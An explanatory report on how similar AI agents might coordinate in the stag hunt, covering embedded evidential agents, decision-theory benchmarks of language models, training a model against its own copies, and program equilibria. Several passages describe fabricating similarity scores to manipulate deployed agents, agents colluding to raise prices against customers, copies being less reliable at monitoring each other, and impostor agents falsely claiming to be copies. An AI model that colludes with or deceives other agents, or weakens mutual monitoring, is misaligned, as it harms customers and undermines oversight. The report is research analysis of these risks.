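An agent can also estimate similarity for itself, as part of predicting what will happen. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of such agents. In standard theory, an agent is uncertain about its environment, which may include other agents, but treats its own policy as separate. An "embedded Bayesian agent" is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including what the agent will do.

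Let *w*(*λ*) be the agent's probability for universe *λ*, and *λ*(*a*) the probability of its taking act *a* in that universe. When it considers *a*, it updates by Bayes' rule, just as it would after an observation:

*w*(*λ* | *a*) = *w*(*λ*) × *λ*(*a*) / Σ *w*(*λ*′) × *λ*′(*a*)

where the sum runs over all the universes. The agent then uses the updated probabilities to predict the payoff from *a*, and chooses the act with the highest prediction. This is evidential decision theory, with a specific account of where the conditional probabilities come from.

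Suppose a hunter thinks there is a 40% chance that its partner runs the same algorithm, and has no idea what either algorithm will choose.

| Universe | Probability | Hunter | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, which returns stag | 0.20 | Stag | Stag |
| Same algorithm, which returns hare | 0.20 | Hare | Hare |
| Different algorithms | 0.15 | Stag | Stag |
| Different algorithms | 0.15 | Stag | Hare |
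| Different algorithms | 0.15 | Hare | Stag |
| Different algorithms | 0.15 | Hare | Hare |

Before considering its own act, the hunter gives its partner a 50% chance of hunting stag, so stag has an expected payoff of 2.5. If the hunter supposes that it hunts stag itself, only the three universes where it does so remain. Their probabilities total 0.5, of which 0.35 comes from cases where the partner also hunts stag. The partner's chance of hunting stag therefore rises to 70% and the expected payoff to 3.5, so the hunter chooses stag.

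The agent has to give every action a nonzero probability, because the value of an action with zero probability would be undefined. Meulemans and colleagues call this a "grain of uncertainty".

Past behaviour can change these estimates. Suppose the hunter starts with only a 10% chance that the two share an algorithm, so stag is worth 2.75. It then learns how both agents acted in earlier two-option choices. Agents with the same algorithm would always choose alike, while agents with different algorithms would do so half the time, so each match doubles the odds that they share one. After one match, the partner has a 59% chance of hunting stag if the hunter does. After two, the chance is 65%, and the hunter switches to stag. A single mismatch would rule out a shared algorithm, unless the algorithm involves chance.

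Meulemans and colleagues also argue that an agent should expect some similarity from the start. If simpler universes are more probable, that favors universes with similar agents, because describing one agent and adding "and another like it" is shorter than describing two unrelated ones. They prove that such an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment, but not that it carries much. A hunter needs enough information to raise its estimated probability that the other hunter will choose stag above 60%.

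### Embedded equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response given its beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to the others'. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are optimal and stable given how similar the agents really are. They intend the second to replace the Nash equilibrium.

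In the stag hunt, exact copies that always match would get 5 each by hunting stag, so hunting hare is not optimal given their true similarity. But they are in a subjective embedded equilibrium if each wrongly believes that its partner would follow it to stag only half the time, because both then hunt hare and never discover the mistake.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective equilibrium if they give the true universe some probability from the start. Reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions. The guaranteed result therefore doesn't rule out two hunters choosing hare.

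*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to real models. In its experiments, agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems, played simple social dilemmas. The agents predicted the results of their possible actions and chose the best one. They consistently settled on stable cooperation, where standard game theory predicts mutual defection.

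In the design Kundu and colleagues describe, each agent had to infer its similarity to the other from a full record of earlier play, without being given a similarity score. The two agents had either played each other or played separately against the same scripted characters. The second arrangement is especially informative because the agents had never met, so neither could be reciprocating the other's earlier behavior.

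These results seem to conflict with the finding that recent models almost always defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The planning method is one likely reason for the difference. A model that answers the question directly can repeat the textbook argument that defecting is dominant. A planner that uses its own predictive model to work out what would follow "I cooperate" may predict that a similar partner will cooperate too. The planner is then using evidential reasoning, whether or not it would endorse it. The record of past play also provides more information than a single similarity score. In a stag hunt, a record could show how often the partner takes risks as well as how similar it is.

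Agents that meet repeatedly can also come to cooperate in other ways. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that cooperate because each considers how its behaviour shapes what the other learns. That influence is causal and doesn't require the agents to be alike.

### False scores and collusion

Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could fabricate similarity scores to manipulate deployed agents, and they advise against using scores that nobody can verify. In the prisoner's dilemma, an attacker could convince a victim that they are similar and then defect, earning 3 instead of 1. The same attack gains the attacker nothing in the standard stag hunt, because hunting hare earns 3 whatever the victim does, though a victim that hunts stag alone gets 0 instead of 3. The attack would benefit the attacker if hunting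 hare earned more when the partner hunted stag.

A false low score may be the greater danger in a stag hunt. It could lead two agents that would have hunted stag to hunt hare instead, lowering each agent's payoff by 2. A competitor of both might gain from this. The experiments suggest that the attack could work, since only low scores changed the models' behaviour.

Accurate similarity scores can also do harm. Suppose two shops use agents that can either keep prices competitive or raise them. Both shops earn more if both raise their prices, but a shop that raises its price alone loses its customers. Raising prices is therefore like hunting stag, and a trustworthy similarity score would help the agents do it together at the customers' expense. For this reason, Tewolde wants tests of cooperation to record who benefits and who is harmed. Kundu and colleagues add that agents that behave alike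 can also fail in the same way, which could destabilise financial markets.

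## Which decision theory language models favour, and how training against copies shifts it

Two models with the same evidence about their partner can still choose differently if one follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which treats a model's own choice as further evidence about its partner, and the other follows causal decision theory (CDT), which does not. Researchers have therefore tried to measure which theory models favour. A 2026 experiment showed that training a model against its own copies can move it towards CDT.

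### Separating skill from attitude

The main test is DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers, such as what CDT recommends. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A model whose attitude answers go against EDT can still get full marks on capability by correctly working out what EDT recommends.

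Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right, so the strongest models now have little room to improve on these questions.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that more skilled models agreed more with EDT. A model's skill on the whole question set still helped to predict its attitude after the researchers controlled for how well it understood the particular scenario. This is evidence against the explanation that all models lean equally towards EDT and the more skilled ones are just better at seeing which answer fits it.

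Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same link among recent Claude models. Both skill and agreement with EDT also rose when the models used more computation for reasoning. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 list no decision theory evaluation in their contents.

In a later analysis, the correlation between skill and rejecting CDT's answers was 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's and 0.8 for all models together. But the attitudes of Anthropic's flagship models correlate just as strongly with their release dates, so something else that changed from one model to the next could be responsible. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, which reports informal questioning of several models, suggests that the people who write about decision theory online may favour such answers. Deference to philosophers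 may also matter, since in another informal test Claude Fable took both boxes by default but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

### Agreement with EDT may be agreement with FDT

The attitude questions measure agreement with EDT and CDT, but not with functional decision theory (FDT), which usually gives the same answers as EDT. The best-known case where the two might differ is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Critics say that EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. Many of EDT's defenders disagree, since a smoker who has noticed the desire learns nothing more from acting on it. Because of this disagreement, DTBench has very few such questions.

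Anthropic looked at 102 responses in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it chose FDT's answer ten times.

In one of these cases, a perfect predictor sends a letter only if either there is no scandal and the recipient will pay $100 million, or there is a scandal costing $150 million and the recipient will refuse. EDT recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But paying does not prevent a scandal, and someone who always refuses gets the letter only when there is already a scandal. Mythos 5 refused, as CDT and FDT recommend. It identified the problem as one from the paper that introduced FDT and noted the expected answer, so its choice may partly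 reflect its training data.

Claude Opus 4.7 fits this pattern less well. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card, says that Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked directly. In comments on the post, members of the DTBench team list 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT, excluding questions that also test something else. They think FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of these, so a preference for FDT cannot explain most of the disagreement.

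The excluded questions show how hard it is to isolate a model's attitude towards CDT and EDT. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 said no, which counts as the CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT could easily give the same answer.

Models often name FDT when asked for their favourite decision theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it 100 times out of 100. EDT and FDT both normally recommend stag when the partner is a copy with the same prompt, but they can disagree when the partner is only similar.

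### Training Kimi K2.6 against its own answers

The 2026 experiment used Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that score well. They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-round prisoner's dilemma with another instance that had the same weights and prompt. In many, each payoff was 1 lower than in the comparison prisoner's dilemma. In others, a lone defector earned 10 instead of 2.

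The prompts never used words such as "cooperate" or "defect". In one, two stallholders each decided whether to hold their price or slash it. In another, each instance wrote a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating.

In an early response to the stallholder prompt, the model recognised that slashing its price was the dominant action, but it reasoned that an identical model would make the same choice, and held its price. After 70 rounds of training, it responded to the same prompt by again noting that the other stallholder was the same model, but concluded that slashing paid more whatever the other did.

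The change extended beyond the games in training. When asked which decision theory was correct, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before. It called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT and two moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of its EDT-only answers. Three of the 24 involved a stag hunt.

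Kimi could defect more often without having adopted CDT. An evidential agent would also defect in the comparison game if it knew exactly how often it cooperates, or if it considered every rate equally likely. In either case, its own choice changes the chance that its copy cooperates by at most 1/3, too little to justify cooperating. Kimi's changed answers to abstract questions are better evidence of a shift in attitude, although it may only have learned to associate CDT with the defections that training rewarded.

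### Why the scoring always favours defection

For each prompt, the training repeated four steps.

1. Kimi wrote 16 answers.
2. Each answer played against each of the other 15, and its grade was its average payoff.
3. The software subtracted the group's average grade from each answer's grade.
4. Training made answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

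Subtracting 1 from every payoff doesn't affect the third step, so we can use the comparison payoffs. Suppose *k* of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperator meets *k* − 1 other cooperators, who give it 2 each, and gets nothing from the defectors. A defector meets all *k* cooperators, who give it 3 each, and 15 − *k* other defectors, who give it 1 each. Their total payoffs are

- cooperator: 2(*k* − 1) = 2*k* − 2
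- defector: 3*k* + (15 − *k*) = 2*k* + 15

The defector's total is 17 higher whatever *k* is, so its grade is 17/15, or about 1.13, higher.

| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.87 | 3.00 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 2.07 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

Defectors always score above the group average and cooperators always score below it, so every mixed group trains the model towards defecting. The average falls from 2 to 1 as defection spreads, but this drop doesn't affect training because the average is subtracted from each grade. An answer that cooperates raises the grades of the other 15 but isn't rewarded for it. Like CDT, the scoring evaluates one choice while holding the others fixed.

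If all 16 answers are the same, none scores above or below the average, so training changes nothing and a model that always cooperated would keep cooperating. One proposed safeguard is to have the model work out which policy it would want every copy to follow, and then follow it. This works at the comparison payoffs, but if the reward for defecting alone is high enough, the best common policy includes some defection, which training can then reinforce.

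### The same scoring in a stag hunt

The experiment did not train Kimi on stag hunts, so the following calculation is this report's own. With the standard payoffs, hare earns 3, and stag earns 5 times the fraction of the other answers that are stag. Stag therefore gets the higher grade when that fraction is above 3/5, which in a group of 16 means at least 10 of the other 15.

| Stag answers among the 16 | Grade for stag | Grade for hare | Training strengthens |
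|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 3 | Hare |
| 8 | 2.33 | 3 | Hare |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3 | Neither |
| 12 | 3.67 | 3 | Stag |
| 15 | 4.67 | 3 | Stag |

When training strengthens an answer, that answer becomes more common in the next group, which strengthens it further. A model that starts well above the tipping point should end up always hunting stag, and one that starts well below it should end up always hunting hare. The causal twins that deliberated step by step behaved the same way.

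The tipping point is exactly 3/5 only for very large groups. Because an answer does not play against itself, a stag answer meets one stag fewer than a hare answer in the same group does. If the model draws *n* answers independently, averaging the push over all the groups it might draw gives a tipping point of

3(*n* − 1) / 5(*n* − 2)

The tipping point is 0.90 for groups of four, 0.70 for groups of eight and 0.64 for groups of 16. With groups of two or three, training never strengthens stag. In a mixed pair, for instance, stag earns 0 and hare earns 3. Grading each answer against a separate, independently drawn group would bring the tipping point back to 3/5.

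Training does less damage here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Copies that sometimes hunt stag, but less than 60% of the time, average less than the 3 they would get by always hunting hare, so settling on hare raises their payoff. But reaching 5 later is then hard, because once every answer is hare, training has no stag answers to reward.

The effect on the model's decision theory should also depend on whether it starts above or below the tipping point. Above it, training equally rewards the model for hunting stag because a copy will choose the same and for hunting stag because most partners do, which is a causal reason. Below it, training penalises both answers and rewards caution. Training on stag hunts could therefore weaken mirror reasoning but won't necessarily do so, unlike training on prisoner's dilemmas.

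### What this implies for production training

Developers are unlikely to train their models on games that so closely resemble a twin prisoner's dilemma. The researchers who trained Kimi think training in other settings with several agents could create similar pressure. Such training might be far more extensive than theirs, but the pressure would probably be weaker and less consistent, and developers might easily override it by training for the attitudes they want. So far, more capable released models have tended to favour CDT less, so any such pressure has not been the main influence.

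In theory, many reinforcement learning methods may encourage CDT because they favour actions that cause high reward, as Anthropic explains. In 2021, Bell and colleagues proved a related result for agents that learn the value of each action from experience. When rewards depend on the agent's overall policy as well as its action, such agents can settle only on policies characteristic of CDT, provided they explore enough. This does not determine which action they settle on in the stag hunt, since CDT can support either.

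The choice of reward may matter more than the presence of copies. If each answer were rewarded with the pair's combined payoff, stag would be worth 3 + 7*q* and hare 6 − 3*q*, where *q* is the share of stag among the other answers. In large groups, the tipping point would fall to 0.3. In the comparison prisoner's dilemma, the same change would make cooperating score higher than defecting, whatever share of the other answers cooperated. A developer training a team of agents to finish a joint task might well reward them this way.

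It is unclear which decision theory developers should want models to favour. Anthropic notes that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with each other better without any contact. That would help two copies in a stag hunt, but it could also make copies less reliable at monitoring each other.

To test the stag hunt prediction, researchers could choose prompts on which a model initially hunts stag about 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and train a separate copy of the model on each set, because training on one prompt can affect behaviour on others. With groups of 16, the copies that start at 30% and 50% should move to hare, and the other two to stag. Lowering hare's payoff from 3 to 2 would reduce the tipping point to about 43%, so the copy that starts at 50% should then move to stag instead. Asking the attitude questions before and after training would show whether the copies that learned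 to hunt hare also became more sympathetic to CDT. Researchers should also repeat the training with partners that are not copies and hunt stag at a fixed rate. If attitudes shifted just as much, playing against copies would not be the cause.

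## Reading the other agent's code or weights before choosing

An agent that can read its partner's program before choosing can work out what the partner will do, as far as the program allows, and make the best reply. It does not have to treat its own choice as evidence of its partner's, so causal and evidential decision theorists can both accept this way of coordinating on stag.

### Submitting programs instead of actions

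In a program game, the players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the players get the usual payoffs for that pair of actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard studied the prisoner's dilemma played by programs that can read each other's code. Ariel Rubinstein returned to it in a 1998 book, and Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. According to Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, all four used essentially the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in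 the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Tennenholtz also proved that, with suitable limits on the programs, a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs that independent strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff (restated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). In the stag hunt the minimax payoff is 3, so the theorem allows equilibria where both players get 5 and equilibria where both get 3.

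### Hunting stag only with identical code

The stag hunt version of CliqueBot hunts stag if the other program is identical to it and hare otherwise. The table shows what you would earn by submitting each of three programs.

| Your program | Partner always hunts hare | Partner always hunts stag | Partner submits the same CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always stag | 0 | 5 | 0 |
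| CliqueBot | 3 | 3 | 5 |

CliqueBot never earns less than a program that always hunts hare, and it earns 5 against itself. Two players who both submit it are in equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 5. A causal reasoner can accept this argument, because the code it submits causally affects what a partner's CliqueBot does.

Access to code creates a new cooperative equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, both agents hunting stag is already an equilibrium without that access, so CliqueBot helps by removing the risk of hunting stag alone.

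Reading the other agent's code does not remove the equilibrium in which both agents hunt hare. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that every pure-strategy equilibrium survives when players submit programs, because each player can submit a program that ignores the other's code. If your partner's program always hunts hare, you get 3 whether you submit a program that always hunts hare or CliqueBot, which hunts stag only with an exact copy of itself, so you have no reason to switch.

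This equilibrium is fragile, however. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, points out that a player with any doubt about what others will submit should avoid a program that is sometimes worse than another and never better. If your partner submits exactly your CliqueBot with probability *r*, you expect 3 + 2*r* from submitting it, which is more than 3 for any *r* above 0.

But *r* may be very small, because two CliqueBots that differ by even one space both hunt hare. If there are ten equally natural ways to write the program and each player picks one at random, each player's expected payoff is only 3.2. The players now have to coordinate on a text instead of an action. They could add a list of approved programs to the code, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone would still have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

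CliqueBot also misses safe opportunities. It hunts hare with a partner that always hunts stag, and gets 3 when it could have had 5.

### Programs that look for a proof

A more tolerant program chooses based on what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written. Barasz and colleagues study one called FairBot. In the stag hunt, FairBot hunts stag if it finds a proof that the other program will hunt stag against it, and otherwise hunts hare. The proof must follow from the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can be used to reason about programs because statements about programs can be written as statements about numbers. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never hunts stag alone, so like CliqueBot it always gets at least 3.

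When two FairBots meet, both hunt stag. This isn't obvious, because each hunts stag if it can prove that the other will, and hare otherwise, so both hunting hare seems equally consistent. The result follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which states that if a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P* itself.

1. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots hunt stag.
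2. If *P* is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other hunts stag, so both hunt stag and *P* is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the code of the two programs, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *P*. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and hunts stag.

Hofstadter worried that superrationality might be like the sentence "This sentence is true", which can consistently be either true or false. Löb's theorem shows that a similar sentence, "This sentence is provable", is provable and therefore true. FairBot searches for a proof instead of relying on a belief that could go either way.

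The result depends on which action the program takes when its search for a proof fails. Consider a reversed FairBot, which hunts stag unless it finds a proof that the other program will hunt hare. Two reversed FairBots both hunt hare, even though their default looks more trusting. Duclaux and colleagues explain that swapping the names of the two actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Since two FairBots can each prove that the other will hunt stag, two reversed FairBots can each prove that the other will hunt hare. The same technique solves the previously open problem of what happens when a FairBot meets a reversed one. The FairBot hunts hare and gets 3, while the reversed FairBot hunts stag alone and gets nothing. Duclaux and colleagues work with the prisoner's dilemma, but their argument doesn't use payoffs, so it also applies to the stag hunt.

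A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch showed that FairBots that only search proofs up to a maximum length still cooperate with each other if that maximum is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked results of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

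Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different axioms. In the prisoner's dilemma, FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though it could safely exploit them. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and design a more complicated program, PrudentBot, to fix it. The fix is unnecessary in the stag hunt, because hunting stag is the best reply to a partner that always hunts stag.

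Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed another variant, close to mirror reasoning, in which a program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". For two exact copies the proof is immediate, because both halves of that statement describe the same program running on the same input. The program lets an agent check the logical correlation that functional decision theory relies on.

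Cooper and colleagues note that an agent using proof search may find it difficult or impossible to prove anything about the other program's output if that program is a large neural network.

### Programs that simulate their partner

An agent that cannot prove what a program will do may still be able to run it. But if both agents do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this problem by giving each program a small chance of stopping instead of running another simulation.

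- With probability *ε*, hunt stag without looking at the other program.
- Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do what it does.

When the program meets itself, each simulation either stops or starts another inside it. Eventually one stops and hunts stag, and each program copies the choice of the one it simulated, so both players always hunt stag and get 5. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

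Unlike CliqueBot and FairBot, this program can end up hunting stag alone. Against a partner that always hunts hare, it hunts stag with probability *ε*, so it averages

0 × *ε* + 3 × (1 − *ε*) = 3 − 3*ε*

A smaller *ε* reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. The table gives the average number of simulations each player runs when two such programs meet. The last column shows the minimum share of partners who must use this program for it to beat always hunting hare, assuming all other partners always hunt hare.

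| *ε* | Payoff against itself | Payoff against always hare | Average simulations | Share of users needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.7 | 9 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 2.97 | 99 | 1.5% |

In the comparison prisoner's dilemma, *ε* can be at most 1/2, because a higher value would reward a player for submitting a program that always defects. The stag hunt has no such limit, since 5 is already the highest payoff.

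The choice of stopping action matters as much as FairBot's default. If both programs stop on hare, they always hunt hare. If A stops on stag and B stops on hare, each with *ε* = 0.1, then A hunts stag about 53% of the time and B about 47%. Their final choices come from separate simulations, so they often differ. A's average payoff is 2.67 and B's is 2.83, both less than the 3 that each would get by always hunting hare.

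Programs built on different principles can still cooperate. Oesterheld proves that FairBot, Critch and colleagues' variant, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another, as long as PrudentBot's settings allow for the simulating program's occasional random cooperation. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them.

### Randomness and larger groups

A partner that chooses at random may act differently in the real game than in a simulation. Suppose a partner ignores your code and hunts stag half the time at random. If you copy its choice from one simulation, you will match its real choice only half the time and average at most 2.75. If the simulation uses the same random numbers as the real game, you will always match and average about 4. An agent that simulates a language model has the same problem unless the simulation and the real run share a seed. It could instead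 run the simulation many times to estimate how often the partner hunts stag, and hunt stag only if the rate is above 60%.

Groups are harder to handle because the number of simulations can grow without end. With three players, each simulation starts nearly two more on average. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs access to the same random sequence. Each program uses it to choose how many steps of an imaginary repeated game to simulate, and gives the simulated programs a later part of the sequence so that they run fewer steps. With shared randomness, these programs can reach any combination of payoffs that gives every player more than its minimax payoff. In Bob Wolf's button game, that includes the outcome in which all twenty players refrain from pressing. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, simulation cannot always achieve everything Tennenholtz's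 theorem allows.

Agents could also run one simulation together, with further joint simulations inside it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) shows that this is equivalent to playing a repeated game. According to the paper, the method could allow worse outcomes than the original game, but agents would probably use it mainly when they all hope to gain. In the standard stag hunt, no equilibrium can give a player less than 3, so the remaining risk is that the agents keep choosing hare.

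Sometimes only one agent can simulate the other, and it must give up some payoff to do so. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies this case and suggests that simulation could help establish trust. In the stag hunt, suppose A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*. If A learns B's choice first, A can match it and expects 3 + 2*p*. Otherwise, A expects 5*p* or 3, whichever is higher. The information is worth most at the break-even probability, *p* = 0.6, where it adds 1.2 to A's payoff. At *p* = 0.95 it adds only 0.15. If B knows that A will simulate it, B should hunt stag, because A will then do the same.

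### Why weights are harder to read than code

Agents that run language models can easily check whether their weights are the same. Each computes a fingerprint of its weights file, a short number that almost certainly changes if any weight does, and they compare the two numbers. This is CliqueBot's test applied to weights, and it has the same weakness. A little extra training changes the fingerprint even if the model still makes the same choices.

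If the weights differ, reading them does not yet reveal what the other agent will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. A network that took another network's weights as input would have to be enormous, and the other network would then have to grow to read it. Weights are also an ambiguous description of behaviour, because a network's internal units can be reordered without changing its behaviour, and separate training runs can produce very different weights that behave similarly.

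Lin and colleagues have language models write their strategies as ordinary programs, which other models can read. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating people's prompts as programs that the models interpret.

### Can language models read each other's strategies?

People found it hard to write programs that read other programs. In a 2013 tournament that Glass describes, entrants submitted programs that received each other's source code, but the top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

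In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can understand strategies written as code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked 12 models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that involved chance.

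Whether 88% accuracy is enough in a stag hunt depends partly on how many programs hunt stag. Suppose a model is equally accurate on stag-hunting and hare-hunting programs. If 30% of programs hunt stag, a program that the model expects to hunt stag will do so 76% of the time, so the model should hunt stag too. If only 10% do, the figure drops to 45% and the model should hunt hare. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test is also easier than a real program game, because the partner in the test never reacts to the program's code.

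The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each game had ten stages, and at every stage after the first, a model could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The programs inspected the opponent's code most at the first stage, then relied more on what the opponent had done. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and often resembled tit for tat.

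The instructions also mattered. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff without deception, some to use deception where it helped, and others just to maximise their payoff. They then calculated which type would spread if successful types became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, and so was an all-deceptive one. As with stag and hare, the starting mix of types determined which one took over.

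Lin and colleagues ran the test closest to a stag hunt. In their "climbing game", two agents each choose one of three actions and always receive the same payoff as each other.

| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Action 1 is best if both agents choose it, but risky because the other agent might not. The agents took turns, and in each turn o4-mini read the partner's program, wrote one in reply, and revised it using the resulting scores and error messages. The agents reached the best outcome, 11 points each, almost immediately. They also quickly found the best outcome in a second game. In that game, they got the highest payoff by choosing different actions and lost points if both chose the first action or both chose the third.

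But this procedure may not lead to stag. If one program always hunts hare, the best reply is to hunt hare, and agents that take turns making best replies will keep hunting hare. Agents can get stuck in the same way at action 2 in the climbing game. A model avoids this only if it starts somewhere better or writes a program that gives its partner a reason to switch. The agents in Lin and colleagues' test also had identical interests and could try out their programs before the final choice.

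Glass replaced code with short prose documents, each of which describes a player's strategy and can refer to the other player's document. One player decides whether to split a sum of money equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and made each decision. One strategy, Mirror, was to share if and only if the other player would share with it.

When Mirror plays against itself, its rule allows either both copies to share or both to keep the money, and Claude chose sharing. Mirror had the highest total score of the nine strategies. Two other recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with at least 96% of Claude's decisions across the tournament.

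This game is not a stag hunt, since keeping the money always pays more in a single round. But a hunter whose strategy is "hunt stag if you would hunt stag with me" faces the same ambiguity. FairBots resolve it using Löb's theorem, whereas Glass's players relied on the model's tendency to choose the cooperative reading. In each of his games, a single model interpreted both documents. If two hunters used different models, the models might read the rule differently, and one hunter could end up hunting stag alone.

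### When a claim to be a copy means nothing

An agent could tell its partner that it is a copy, without any inspection. Aumann's 1990 argument about promises also applies to such claims. In his version of the stag hunt, players get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Even a player who plans to hunt hare therefore gains by promising stag, since it gets 8 instead of 7 if its partner believes the promise and hunts stag. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

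Suppose a lone hare hunter gets 4 instead of 3 in our stag hunt, which makes the break-even probability 3/4. Suppose also that 30% of the agents you meet are copies that will hunt stag with you, and the rest will hunt hare. Both kinds of agent gain if you hunt stag, so all of them will claim to be copies. After hearing the claim, you should still put the chance that your partner will hunt stag at 30%. Since that is below 3/4, you should hunt hare.

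With the standard payoffs, a hare hunter has no reason to lie, though no reason to be honest either, so the claim could be informative. Promises were informative for the students in Clark and colleagues' experiment when hare paid a fixed amount. A competitor that gains when you hunt stag alone would have a reason to lie.

The economist Joseph Farrell gave a reason to trust such promises: a player who is sure that the partner will believe the promise does best by keeping it. The same is true of an agent that falsely claims to be a copy of you. If it is certain that the lie will make you hunt stag, it gets 5 by hunting stag and only 4 by hunting hare. The lie is dangerous when the agent is less than 75% sure you will believe it, because it will then hunt hare, even though it still gains if you hunt stag.

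An agent cannot verify that another agent is a copy just by asking questions that only a copy would answer in a particular way. If the model is publicly available, an impostor can pass the questions to a real copy and return its answers.

### What verified identity would require

A useful check has to cover everything that could change the choice. For a language model, this includes:

- the weights, how they are rounded, and the software that runs them
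- all the text the model receives, including private instructions and notes from earlier sessions
- the tools it can use, especially any program that can replace its answer
- the sampling settings, and whether the agents share a random seed
- some assurance that the inspected agent is the one that will act, and that nobody will change it afterwards.

Duclaux and colleagues consider incomplete checks, where each player can make its program take any action without changing what the other program sees. They prove that the equilibrium outcomes in definite actions are then the same as in the original game, however much other information the programs reveal. The theorem covers agents that check only each other's weights, if their owners can freely change the prompts. In the prisoner's dilemma, such agents both defect.

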